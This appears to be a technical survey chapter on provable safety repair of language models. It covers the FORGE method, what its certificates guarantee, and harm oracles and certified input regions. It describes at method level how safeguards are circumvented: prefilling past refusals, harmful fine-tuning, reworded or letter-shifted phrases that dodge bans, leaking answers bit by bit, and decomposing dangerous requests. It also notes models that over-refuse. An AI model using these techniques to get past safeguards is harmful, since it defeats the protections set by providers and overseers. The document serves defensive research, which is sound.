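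Later work has offered explanations. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues argue that once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest so confidently that training has little to correct. Their proof assumes that the next token's probability approaches 1. The probabilities they measured rise after the first few tokens but stay well below 1. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a stronger training signal.

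The weakness persisted in newer models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer but refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens. Training a version of Gemma 2 on responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals raised its refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens from 0.4 percent to 58.1 percent.

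There are signs of progress since then. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that, at positions 20 to 100, suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models continue a misaligned course of action that someone has written into their earlier output. GPT-5.2 avoided doing so about 94 percent of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, about 58 percent. But continuing a misaligned action isn't quite the same as answering a harmful question. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

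Prefilling can bypass a guaranteed repair. If the repair guarantees that the model's first token will be "Sorry" and an attacker supplies the first 25 tokens, the model never generates the token that the guarantee covers. Guaranteeing a longer opening doesn't solve this. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful passages into the middle of refusals and found that the model could switch to a harmful answer even after a long refusal. These attacks require write access to the response, which anyone who runs an open-weight model has.

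### How FORGE repairs a response

Hsu and colleagues published FORGE in October 2026. In five steps, it looks for the point where a response goes wrong and changes the model there. It doesn't set the wording of the response in advance.

1. FORGE generates a response by greedy decoding, and a toxicity classifier scores the text from 0 to 1 after every token. The first position where the score exceeds 0.1 is the onset.
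2. It removes each of the last five tokens in turn and scores the text again. The token whose removal lowers the score most marks the position to repair.
3. It takes the 30 highest-scoring candidates for that position, substitutes each one, lets the model continue and scores the results. Candidates that keep the score above 0.1 count as toxic and the others as safe.
4. It solves a quadratic program for a small edit that puts the highest-scoring safe candidate at least 0.1 ahead of the few highest-scoring toxic ones.
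5. It generates the whole response again with the edited model. If the toxicity has risen by more than 0.02, FORGE undoes the edit, adds the offending token to its list and tries again. Otherwise it keeps the edit and scans the rest of the response.

Suppose a response reads "She is always so stupid", and the score jumps from 0.03 to 0.45 at the last word. Removing "always" barely changes the score, but removing "stupid" brings it back to 0.03, so FORGE repairs that position. If "dumb" and "stupid" are the leading toxic candidates and "busy" is the leading safe one, the edit must rank "busy" above both.

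The program also protects existing behavior by requiring the original top token to keep a lead of 0.1 at certain positions. These are the positions that FORGE has already repaired, in this response or earlier ones, and every position in the model's continuations of 50 neutral prompts about subjects such as weather and geography.

FORGE restricts the form of the edit to keep the program small. GPT-2's output head has 50,257 rows of 768 weights, or 38.6 million weights. FORGE computes the four main patterns by which these rows vary and allows only changes that combine them, which leaves 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers to solve for. As a result, each edit slightly changes the rows of nearly all tokens, whereas the single-row edit for "Sorry" changed only one.

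A second version, FORGE-NS, keeps the search and the final check but edits the middle and later layers of the network. It adapts AlphaEdit, a method for updating facts a model has learned. FORGE-NS collects internal vectors from neutral text and removes from each edit the part that would affect them. It does not solve any inequalities, so it does not guarantee any margins.

### Results on gender bias

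Hsu and colleagues tested both versions on five models of up to 3 billion parameters. The prompts, from the HolisticBias benchmark, mention people by gender or sex. The repair used a few dozen of them, and the evaluation used 1,886 others. To calculate the bias score, Hsu and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the continuations for each demographic group and added up the groups' distances from the overall average. The table shows the fall in this score, followed by the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

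| Model | FORGE, output head | FORGE-NS | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3% / 7.4% | 94.1% / 3.1% | 76.8% / 26.5% | 92.3% / 407% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0% / 6.9% | 77.5% / 0.4% | 58.1% / 108% | 84.4% / 8,188% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.9% / 6.3% | 77.8% / 0.1% | 56.8% / 20.6% | 87.8% / 3,110% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.0% / 20.4% | 99.5% / 20.0% | −7.3% / 69.4% | 94.3% / 7,438% |
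| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4% / 11.9% | 98.7% / 10.5% | 20.7% / 188% | 96.9% / 29,620% |

A model that was equally toxic about everyone would have a bias score of zero, so the toxicity figures matter too. Average toxicity fell by 70.5 to 93.7 percent across the two versions of FORGE. On GPT-2, the output-head version achieved its result with very little material. Only 9 of the 42 repair prompts needed an edit, and FORGE solved 17 quadratic programs for them and kept 16 of the edits. (An appendix counts 36 to 40 prompts per model as taking part, presumably including ones that FORGE scanned but didn't need to change.)

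FORGE-NS did better on GPT-2 and Llama, while editing the output head did better on Qwen. To find out why, Hsu and colleagues switched off parts of the network one layer at a time and measured how much the toxicity dropped. In Llama-3.2-1B, the most influential layer was 67 percent of the way through the network, just inside the range that FORGE-NS edits. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was more than 90 percent of the way through, close to the output head. The position of the most influential layer plausibly explains which method did better, but the evidence comes from only two models.

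Full fine-tuning raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 13.9 to over 4,000, which means the model could no longer write. The training had no limit on perplexity and continued until the bias stopped improving, so Hsu and colleagues repeated it on GPT-2 with a limit.

| Perplexity limit | Fall in bias | Rise in perplexity | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the original | 82.6% | 22.9% | 1 |
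| 1.5 times | 79.0% | 51.8% | 2 |
| 2 times | 89.3% | 136.3% | 4 |
| 3 times | 88.2% | 224.7% | 6 |

Under the strictest limit, fine-tuning reduced bias more than FORGE's output-head version did, but it raised perplexity about three times as much. FORGE-NS was better on both measures. The advantage over fine-tuning on GPT-2 is therefore real but much smaller than in the main results. Its size on the other four models is unknown because the rerun covered only GPT-2.

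LoRA is the closer comparison for the solver, since Hsu and colleagues also applied it to the output head. On GPT-2, LoRA reduced bias slightly more than the solver but raised perplexity by 26.5 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for the solver. The methods also had different goals, with LoRA lowering the probability of toxic continuations and FORGE selecting a safe replacement to which the model already assigned a high probability. Selecting a likely replacement may explain part of the difference in results.

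FORGE was also more predictable than fine-tuning with few examples. As the number of GPT-2 repair prompts increased from 1 to 42, the bias of the output-head version fell in steps and never rose, while the results of both kinds of fine-tuning rose and fell. This matters because a developer who has just learned of a failure may have only a handful of examples.

### What the certificates cover

FORGE comes with three certificates, and all of them concern prompts and positions that took part in the repair.

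The certificate for a repaired position covers only the safe token's lead over the listed toxic tokens. The list contains only a few of the 30 candidates, and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Since each edit shifts the scores of nearly all tokens, an unlisted and possibly toxic token could end up with the highest score. The engineer could rule this out by requiring the safe token to beat all other tokens, as in the refusal example. She could also check which token the edited model picks, as FORGE does when it regenerates the response.

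The certificate for protected positions has a similar gap. As written, it requires the original token to stay ahead of only one named competitor, usually the runner-up, so a token originally in third place could still overtake both.

The remaining certificate, the only one about the whole response, is that no accepted edit raises the response's toxicity by more than 0.02. FORGE allows up to 15 edits per prompt, so the certificate permits a total increase of 0.30, three times the threshold that triggers a repair. It doesn't establish that the finished response is below that threshold.

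The results on GPT-2 were better than this worst case. The nine prompts needed fewer than two edits each on average, and FORGE stopped on all nine because no part of the response still scored above 0.1. However, FORGE repairs prompts one after another, and this certificate only compares successive edits for the same prompt. An edit for the ninth prompt could change an early token in the response to the first. The model would then be writing a different text, and the inequalities at later positions would refer to hidden states that no longer occur. Running the finished model on all nine prompts would take seconds and show whether the repairs still held, and a record of those runs would be a stronger guarantee than the certificate.

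### Shared input and output weights

The proofs for individual positions hold only if the output head has its own copy of the weights, as in the refusal example. But all five models in the FORGE experiments use one matrix for both input and output. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page describes an output layer "with weights tied to the input embeddings". Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card lists shared embeddings for the 1B and 3B models, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) does the same for its 1.5B and 3B models.

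Hsu and colleagues don't mention shared weights or say whether they separated the two uses before editing. The proofs stand if they did, but otherwise each edit also changed the hidden states. The edits changed the matrix by between 2.1 percent (Llama-3.2-1B) and 9.2 percent (Qwen2.5-1.5B) of its overall size, which could easily be enough to erase a margin of 0.1. The test results are valid either way because they come from running the edited models, and so is the limit of 0.02 per edit, because FORGE checks it on the regenerated response.

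Separating the matrices is simple but makes the model bigger. For the smallest GPT-2, the copy adds 38.6 million weights to about 124 million. Many larger models already keep the two matrices separate; *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as examples. Another option is to leave the stored matrix unchanged and apply the correction only at the output step, as *HeadEdit* (2026) does for a different kind of edit.

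### What voids a certificate in service

Even a flawless certificate applies only to a calculation with particular weights, input tokens and number format, and with greedy decoding. Any of these can change once the model is deployed.

The text around the request changes most often. A system prompt, an earlier exchange or even a different date can give the same question a different hidden state. Llama's default chat template inserts the current date, so Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to hold it constant to make runs comparable. A certificate for a prompt in that template would no longer apply once the date changed. Larger additions can reverse a decision. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in one model an argument excusing a harmful request turned a firm refusal into compliance, while an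 incriminating argument made the model refuse a harmless request.

Sampling breaks a whole-sentence guarantee because one different token changes all the hidden states after it. At temperature 1, Larsen found that between 12.6 and 23.6 percent of harmful prompts got different verdicts across five runs, depending on the model. Borderline cases were the most unstable. Across all the settings tried on Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

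Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes both the output head and the hidden states. Meta's quantized versions of Llama 3.2, for example, use 4 bits for the weights inside the transformer layers and 8 bits for the output layer. Kaya measured the effect of quantization on chat versions of two models from the FORGE experiments, after prefilling the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B matched the original's response token for token on only 8 percent of prompts, and the 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B did so on 35 percent. The overall rate of harmful responses hardly changed, but about 10 percent of the individual verdicts did. Because a certificate applies to individual prompts, a stable overall rate doesn't show that it still holds after quantization.

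At 4 bits, the averages also changed, in opposite directions for the two models. With a compliant opening, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful responses rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. A different 4-bit format changed neither model significantly, so Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each quantized copy with its original.

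Operators can also quantize the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. This changes the hidden states but not the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the share of refusals that turned into compliance. At 4 bits, it was 0.4 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 20.2 percent for Mistral-7B. At 2 bits, it was 91.8 percent for Gemma and 82.5 percent for Mistral.

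Rounding errors, which can change even a greedy response, also weaken proofs. They can make a result depend on the order of operations. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic need not hold for the program that runs. They built networks that change their behavior when they detect a particular precision or order of operations, and these misled every verifier they tested. An ordinary repaired model contains no such detector, but a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier can't rely on a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

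Later training changes the weights themselves. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited facts in language models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated data. The success of the edits fell by 38 percent on average after full fine-tuning and by 29 percent after LoRA. Edits made with AlphaEdit, the basis of FORGE-NS, were especially fragile, apparently because they use directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so further training can overwrite them without raising the training loss. Safety training can be lost even faster when someone deliberately removes it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent after six training steps. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that noise and hardware faults can also weaken safety behavior.

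An operator can deal with many of these problems by rechecking the model after updating or quantizing it. She can run it on every repair prompt with the real system prompt, software and hardware, and repair it again if a check fails. Kaya regenerated 100 responses with each of two models, using the same weights and software, and every response matched the original, so a stable setup is possible. But the operator can't check in advance everything that users might write before the request, and if the model is open-weight, she doesn't control the weights or the decoding settings either.

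### No published test on refusals

Hsu and colleagues call FORGE the first provable repair of generative language models, and they tested it on toxic continuations. Nobody appears to have published a test of guaranteed repair on jailbreaks or on refusals in a chat model.

FORGE would need changes before it could repair a failure to refuse. It looks for the point where the text becomes toxic, but a harmful response to the embezzlement question can be polite throughout. With a classifier that also took the request as input and detected harmful advice, FORGE might find the onset in the middle of a sentence about expense reports. It would then choose the harmless word with the highest probability for that position, which could leave the rest of the advice intact. A better repair would force a refusal from the first token, as in the ten-token example.

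The bias results are also weak evidence of how well such a repair would work against jailbreaks. The test prompts came from the same part of the same benchmark as the repair prompts, so their hidden states were probably similar, and an edit for nine prompts could carry over to many others. Disguised versions of a harmful request may have much less in common.

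## Stating harm as a condition that can be proved

The repairs described so far guarantee inequalities between scores, but the engineer wants a model that doesn't help people embezzle money. In the definition of guaranteed repair, only P, the condition on the output, connects the two. If a response that teaches embezzlement satisfies P, the repaired model can still give that response, even when the proof is correct. The table compares four candidates for P, from the easiest to check to the one people want.

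| Condition on the response | What a proof can establish | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| It starts with a refusal phrase | It holds for listed prompts, or for all prompts if software adds the phrase | Harmful advice after the phrase |
| It never contains a forbidden string | It holds for all prompts if the decoder blocks the string | The same advice in other words or in code |
| A harm oracle scores it below a threshold | It holds for all prompts if software withholds the rest | Whatever the oracle misjudges |
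| It helps no reader to do harm | Nothing, without assumptions about what readers know and want | Harm by readers who don't fit the assumptions |

### Conditions on the wording

An engineer can satisfy the refusal condition for every prompt without changing any of the model's weights, by making the software print "Sorry, I can't help with that." before whatever the model writes. Models sometimes produce similar responses on their own. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes responses that open with a refusal or a warning and still advance the harmful goal.

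In their benchmark, therefore, a response can contain a refusal phrase and still count as a violation. Unless a response is a clear refusal, it gets two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that condemns embezzlement and then explains how to fake the expense reports scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it is a violation. A response can also be harmless without being a refusal, for example if it explains in general terms why companies audit expenses.

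The engineer can extend the token ban from the first section to forbidden phrases by blocking any token that would complete one. The ban still holds for every prompt, but rewording gets around it. If the phrase is "fake expense reports", the model can write "invented receipts", "fake expence reports" or "idnh hashqvh uhsruwv", the original phrase with each letter moved three places forward in the alphabet.

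A stricter option is to allow only approved text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an email assistant that can only choose from a list of templates, such as a notice that someone requests a meeting, while other software fills in the names and times. People can inspect every template in advance, so this guarantee covers content as well as form. But the restriction also removes most of the reason for using a language model. If requests must match templates too and the model is deterministic, a lookup table can replace the model.

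Even a short list of permitted responses can leak information. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, the system permits only two responses. The user asks the model to work out a forbidden answer silently, convert it to bits, and give one response if the first bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The user repeats this in a new conversation for each remaining bit, so an answer of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests at eight bits per character. The attack requires a model that can do this reliably, and it fails if the system also restricts what users can ask. But it shows that a condition applied to each response separately doesn't limit what many responses convey together.

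### Protecting legitimate use

A model that refuses every request satisfies all four conditions, just as it satisfies the specification "refuse on X". Maple and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, where "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests stated plainly. These models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even harmless requests. Alternatively, they may have misunderstood the prompts, or the automatic judge may have made mistakes.

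A protected set guards against blanket refusals, but the requests in it need their own output condition. For the text classifiers in the WARP experiments, that condition was the correct label. A useful chatbot response is about as hard to define as a harmful one, so the simplest condition to check is that the repaired model gives the same responses as before.

### Scores from a harm oracle

A harm oracle is a program or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. In FORGE, the toxicity classifier is the oracle. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to satisfy an oracle on every prompt without repairing the model. The system runs the oracle on each finished response and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. The proof requires only that the model and the oracle always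 finish running and that an acceptable replacement exists. Melo and colleagues add that the main difficulty in practice is defining the oracle.

Most harm oracles today are language models, and they make many mistakes on responses to jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues calibrated theirs against 859 human-labeled responses. The best combination they found missed 16.4 percent of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. Given 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, a filter with these error rates would let about 16 harmful responses through and block about 341 safe ones. The guarantee would still hold, because every response that reached a user would have passed the oracle. The error rates are probably lower for ordinary conversations, since responses to jailbreaks are often encoded or embedded in stories.

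*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. It tests four widely used judges on responses from four models under five kinds of attack, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Changing the threshold didn't help much. One judge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack.

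These figures exaggerate the error rate on a typical mix of responses. Human labelers saw only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, and they rated 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful. This selection left out easy cases, such as plain refusals. But hard cases matter for repair, because an algorithm that searches for text with a low harm score is likely to find text that the oracle misjudges. If it tries ten harmful continuations and the oracle misses each with an independent probability of 16.4 percent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one passes.

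Attacks that search for high scores already exploit such errors. Best-of-N sampling generates up to 10,000 responses to variations of a prompt and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it appeared to be the strongest attack but became the weakest after a correction for false alarms. A repair would search for text with low scores instead, and a refusal phrase may be an easy way to get them. The paper cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent. A repair that makes a model say "Sorry" could therefore lower the harm score without removing the harmful advice.

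Oracles tend to make the same mistakes, so combining several helps less than expected. On responses that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge was right 17 percent of the time and another 30 percent. Error rates also vary with the model that wrote the text. The same judge was right on 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58 percent of Gemma-27B's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checks its judge against 600 human labels and breaks down the errors by model and by type of harm. A repair can change how a model writes, so the engineer should recheck the oracle on the repaired model's responses.

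Some of the errors arise because people disagree about what counts as harmful. When nine reviewers labeled the same 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.63 on enablement and 0.54 on legitimization. A single reviewer labeled the other 819.

### Undecidability and its limits

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no oracle can be perfect. They start with programs, which chatbots often write. A provider might forbid programs that delete a stranger's files. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For instance, a program could run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation finishes. An oracle that always judged such programs correctly could determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that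 no algorithm can do this.

The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and it applies only to text whose harm depends on what a program does, which excludes advice about expense reports. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs and outputs are bounded, so they add an argument that doesn't need unlimited memory. It assumes the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that encoding forbidden text leaves it forbidden if the user can decode it. Some code turns the embezzlement advice into the sentence "The meeting is at noon." The oracle can't determine which codes the user has, so it must forbid this sentence and, by the same reasoning, every other sentence.

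This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but those assumptions are very strong. To design a code that turns a particular piece of advice into that sentence, the user would already need to know the advice. Ordinary encryption avoids this problem, but it produces unreadable text, which a filter could block. The argument also assumes that the oracle sees only the response. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their result for bounded outputs doesn't apply if the oracle also reads the request, which might contain the instructions for the code.

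Melo and colleagues respond to the general claim of undecidability by pointing out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its inputs are also limited in length, someone could in principle run it on every input and check each output with the oracle. The question is therefore decidable, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a check settles the question for only one fixed system and that no algorithm can settle it for all finite systems. This objection matters for AI that rewrites itself, but a repaired model stays the same until its next update.

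Rice's theorem also allows an oracle that is deliberately too strict. An oracle that rejects every program it can't prove harmless never accepts a harmful one, but it also rejects many harmless ones. Incomplete verifiers involve the same tradeoff. This approach works for programs because the provider can define the forbidden behavior precisely, for example as deleting files outside a given folder. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice in ordinary prose.

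### A small probability for every prompt

Another option is to prove that a forbidden response is very unlikely, whatever the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that should stick to one subject. Its method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about that subject.

The chatbot drafts a response y of N tokens. The program compares the probability that the chatbot gave this response with G(y), the probability that the guide model gives it without seeing the prompt. If the chatbot's probability is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where k is a setting, the user gets the response. Otherwise the program discards the draft and tries again, and after T failures it declines to answer. No prompt can therefore make the system return y with a probability above

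T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

With k = 5 and T = 1, consider a response of 20 tokens. If the response is off topic and the guide model assigns each token a probability of 0.001, the bound is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If it is on topic and each token has a probability of 0.05, the bound is above 1 and so restricts nothing. A jailbreak can change what the chatbot drafts, but not the probability that the guide model assigns to a given response.

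Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions with Llama-3-8B as the chatbot. To measure usefulness, they scored the system on a medical benchmark, counting only correct answers that it would let through. The score was 73.4 percent without a guarantee. It fell to 66.7 percent when they required every off-topic response in their test data to have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7 percent when the limit was 1 in 10 billion.

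The bound applies to one exact response at a time, but the same advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways. If a trillion wordings each have a bound of 1 in 10 billion, the bounds add up to 100, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues can't calculate the true total because nobody can list all the forbidden responses, so they check a sample. VALID also checks whether a response is on topic, not whether it is harmful. It could stop a medical chatbot from discussing expense fraud, but probably not from giving dangerous medical advice. And because the guide model isn't given the question, a tax chatbot could answer "Once a year" whether the user asked how often to file tax reports or how often to shower.

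### Helping no one to do harm

*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer information requests, comes close to stating the condition people want. On its dual-use scale, a response fails if a reader with a harmful goal is measurably closer to it after reading the response. A human reviewer can apply this rule, but it doesn't fit the definition of repair, where P is a condition on the output for one input. Whether a response helps a reader also depends on what they already know and what other responses have told them.

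Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks, in separate conversations, for an email that invites someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that emails a file. Each has legitimate uses, but together they make spyware. An oracle that sees only one conversation at a time can't detect the combination. The attack requires that the user know how to combine the parts and that the parts give him something new. He would learn nothing, for example, from being given the individual letters of a forbidden text, even though each letter is permitted.

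*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much a model helps an attacker. If the attacker assigns probability p to the correct answer to a dangerous question before talking to the model, and q afterwards, the leak is q · log(q/p). With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leak of 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives only 0.02, because the attacker still doubts the answer.

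In one experiment, small models attacked a larger model, protected by a safety classifier, to get answers to questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. In biology, breaking a question into innocent-looking parts leaked about twice as much as PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak (0.95 versus 0.43 for one attacking model, and 0.59 versus 0.28 for the other). It also triggered the classifier less often. In chemistry, the advantage was statistically significant for only one attacker.

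The same paper describes a defense with a proven limit on the expected leak over a fixed number of requests. It withholds responses at random, more often when the worst-case leak is larger. To use it, a provider has to specify the dangerous questions, their answers and the attacker's initial beliefs. The paper also proves that any defense of this kind makes the model less useful to honest users.

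### The same request from different people

A request is dual-use if the response has both legitimate and harmful uses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives the example of asking which documents are needed to verify a person's identity. A notary might ask this before a signing, and so might someone who plans to impersonate another person. If both send the same text, a deterministic model gives both the same response. It therefore cannot satisfy a specification that requires it to help the notary and refuse the impersonator, just as no edit to the output head can separate two prompts with the same hidden state.

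The engineer has to choose one response for both users, and people disagree about what it should be. In a user study reported in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 14.7 percent of participants were inclined to refuse an ambiguous request related to identity theft, and 28.4 percent were neutral or unsure. For a request related to cyberattacks, the figures were 34.7 and 42.1 percent, and for one related to bomb making, 66.3 and 21.1 percent. In some cases, a general explanation without practical details could help the honest user and be of little use to the malicious one.

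*Blind Refusal* (2026) classifies knowledge as dual-use if someone could take it from a helpful response and use it to cause harm in a completely different situation. This test doesn't depend on who asks. It makes such requests easier to identify, but the provider still has to decide whether to answer them.

A model could treat the two people differently if it had reliable information about them. Claims in the prompt aren't reliable, because anyone can write that they are a notary. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that providers sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require proof of identity or a professional certificate for each. In guaranteed repair, each input would then be a prompt together with a verified credential, so P could require the model to help one user and refuse another.

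Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of requests. The proposal is untested. It would link people's identities to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the certificates. It would also need a classifier to assign responses to categories, and the classifier would make mistakes.

### Proofs about the software around the model

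A condition is much easier to prove when it concerns an action rather than the meaning of a text. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments and requires a second person to approve any payment above $1,000. A program between the model and the bank can enforce this rule for every prompt, including jailbreaks, because it only has to check the amount and the approval record.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) builds checks of this kind with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a small program permits the action only if it meets the stated conditions. In a test with simulated file operations, the program blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions or similar operations.

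Koomullil's target was 95 percent. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the stated conditions didn't cover them, so again a correct proof guaranteed only what had been specified. Here, at least, the missing conditions were visible in the log. It is also easier to write a complete set of rules for file operations than for everything a chatbot might say.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest using security levels in a similar way. Each user, model, file and tool gets a level of trust, and a tool accepts instructions only from a source at its own level or higher. If a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to transfer money, an assistant working at the stranger's level can't operate the payment tool, even if it tries to follow them. Strict levels also block useful information, so Glukhov and colleagues would let approved templates pass between levels. None of these designs prevents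 a chatbot from explaining how to fake an expense report, because it can do that without tools.

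## How much text a certified region can cover

Suppose the engineer requires the response to begin with a refusal. She still has to decide which inputs this requirement covers. A repair for listed prompts covers "How do I embezzle money from my employer?" only in exactly those words. To prove anything about versions that nobody has written yet, she needs a rule that determines which texts belong to the region. She could include everything within a fixed distance of the vectors that represent the prompt, allow a certain number of tokens to change, allow extra text at the end, or include every paraphrase.

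### Balls that contain one prompt

A language model first looks up a vector called an embedding for each input token. A ball around an embedding contains infinitely many vectors, but the model has only about 50,000 tokens, and their embeddings are isolated points. Suppose "money" has the embedding (1.0, 2.0) and its nearest neighbor, "cash", has (1.3, 2.4), which is 0.5 away. A proof for a ball of radius 0.4 around "money" then covers no other word, and a user can't type any of the other vectors in the ball.

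The same holds for a whole prompt. Any other prompt of the same length differs in at least one token, so it is at least as far away as that token's nearest neighbor. Inserting a word changes more of the prompt. If a user writes "So how do I embezzle money", every token after "So" moves one place to the right, and nearly every position holds a different vector.

An engineer can check which other words fall inside a ball around one word's embedding by measuring its distance to the other 49,999 embeddings. This check is harder for Hsu and colleagues' certified radius, which applies to vectors deep inside the network, where no table lists the possible values.

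### Counting texts

Regions defined by tokens contain real texts that can be counted. If a prompt has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, each token has 49,999 alternatives, which gives 999,980 texts with one replaced token. For two replaced tokens, there are 190 pairs of positions and 49,999² ways to fill each pair, which gives about 475 billion texts.

| Region around a 20-token prompt | Texts in the region |
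|---|---|
| One token replaced | about 1 million |
| Two tokens replaced | about 4.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Any tokens replaced, each by one of three listed synonyms | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | about 9.5 × 10⁹³ |
| Every text of 20 tokens | about 9.5 × 10⁹³ |

At 1,000 prompts per second, the engineer would need 17 minutes to run the model on every text with one replaced token. She would need no theory, because the region is a long list of texts. Running the model on every text with two replaced tokens would take 15 years.

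The number of texts in a region is a poor measure of how useful the region is. Most replacements turn the prompt into nonsense, such as "How do I embezzle giraffe from my employer?" The region of added endings is as large as the set of all 20-token texts, but every text in it begins with the same sentence. A request for "a discreet way to skim cash off the company I work for" is outside every region except the one in the last row, and it is in that region only if the new wording also has 20 tokens.

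### Erase-and-check

The region of added endings is still useful, because automated attacks often append a string of gibberish to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for this region without proving anything about the inside of a network. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The procedure checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the classifier flags any of these texts, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

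Suppose the classifier flags the embezzlement question, and someone adds 15 tokens to the end of it. After 15 deletions, only the original question is left, and the classifier flags it, whatever the 15 tokens were. With d = 20, 21 checks cover all 9.5 × 10⁹³ endings.

The number of checks rises quickly if the extra tokens can be somewhere other than the end of the prompt. For up to d tokens added at the end, it grows in proportion to d. For a single block inserted anywhere in a text of n tokens, the procedure has to try deleting every possible block, so the number of checks grows in proportion to n times d. For tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to try deleting every possible subset of up to d tokens, and the number grows roughly as n^d.

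| Up to 20 tokens added to a 20-token prompt | Checks on the resulting 40 tokens |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| As one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered | about 6.2 × 10¹¹ |

Kumar and colleagues measured a running time of at most 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens, using a small classifier based on DistilBERT. For scattered tokens, the time was 0.32 seconds for two, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens.

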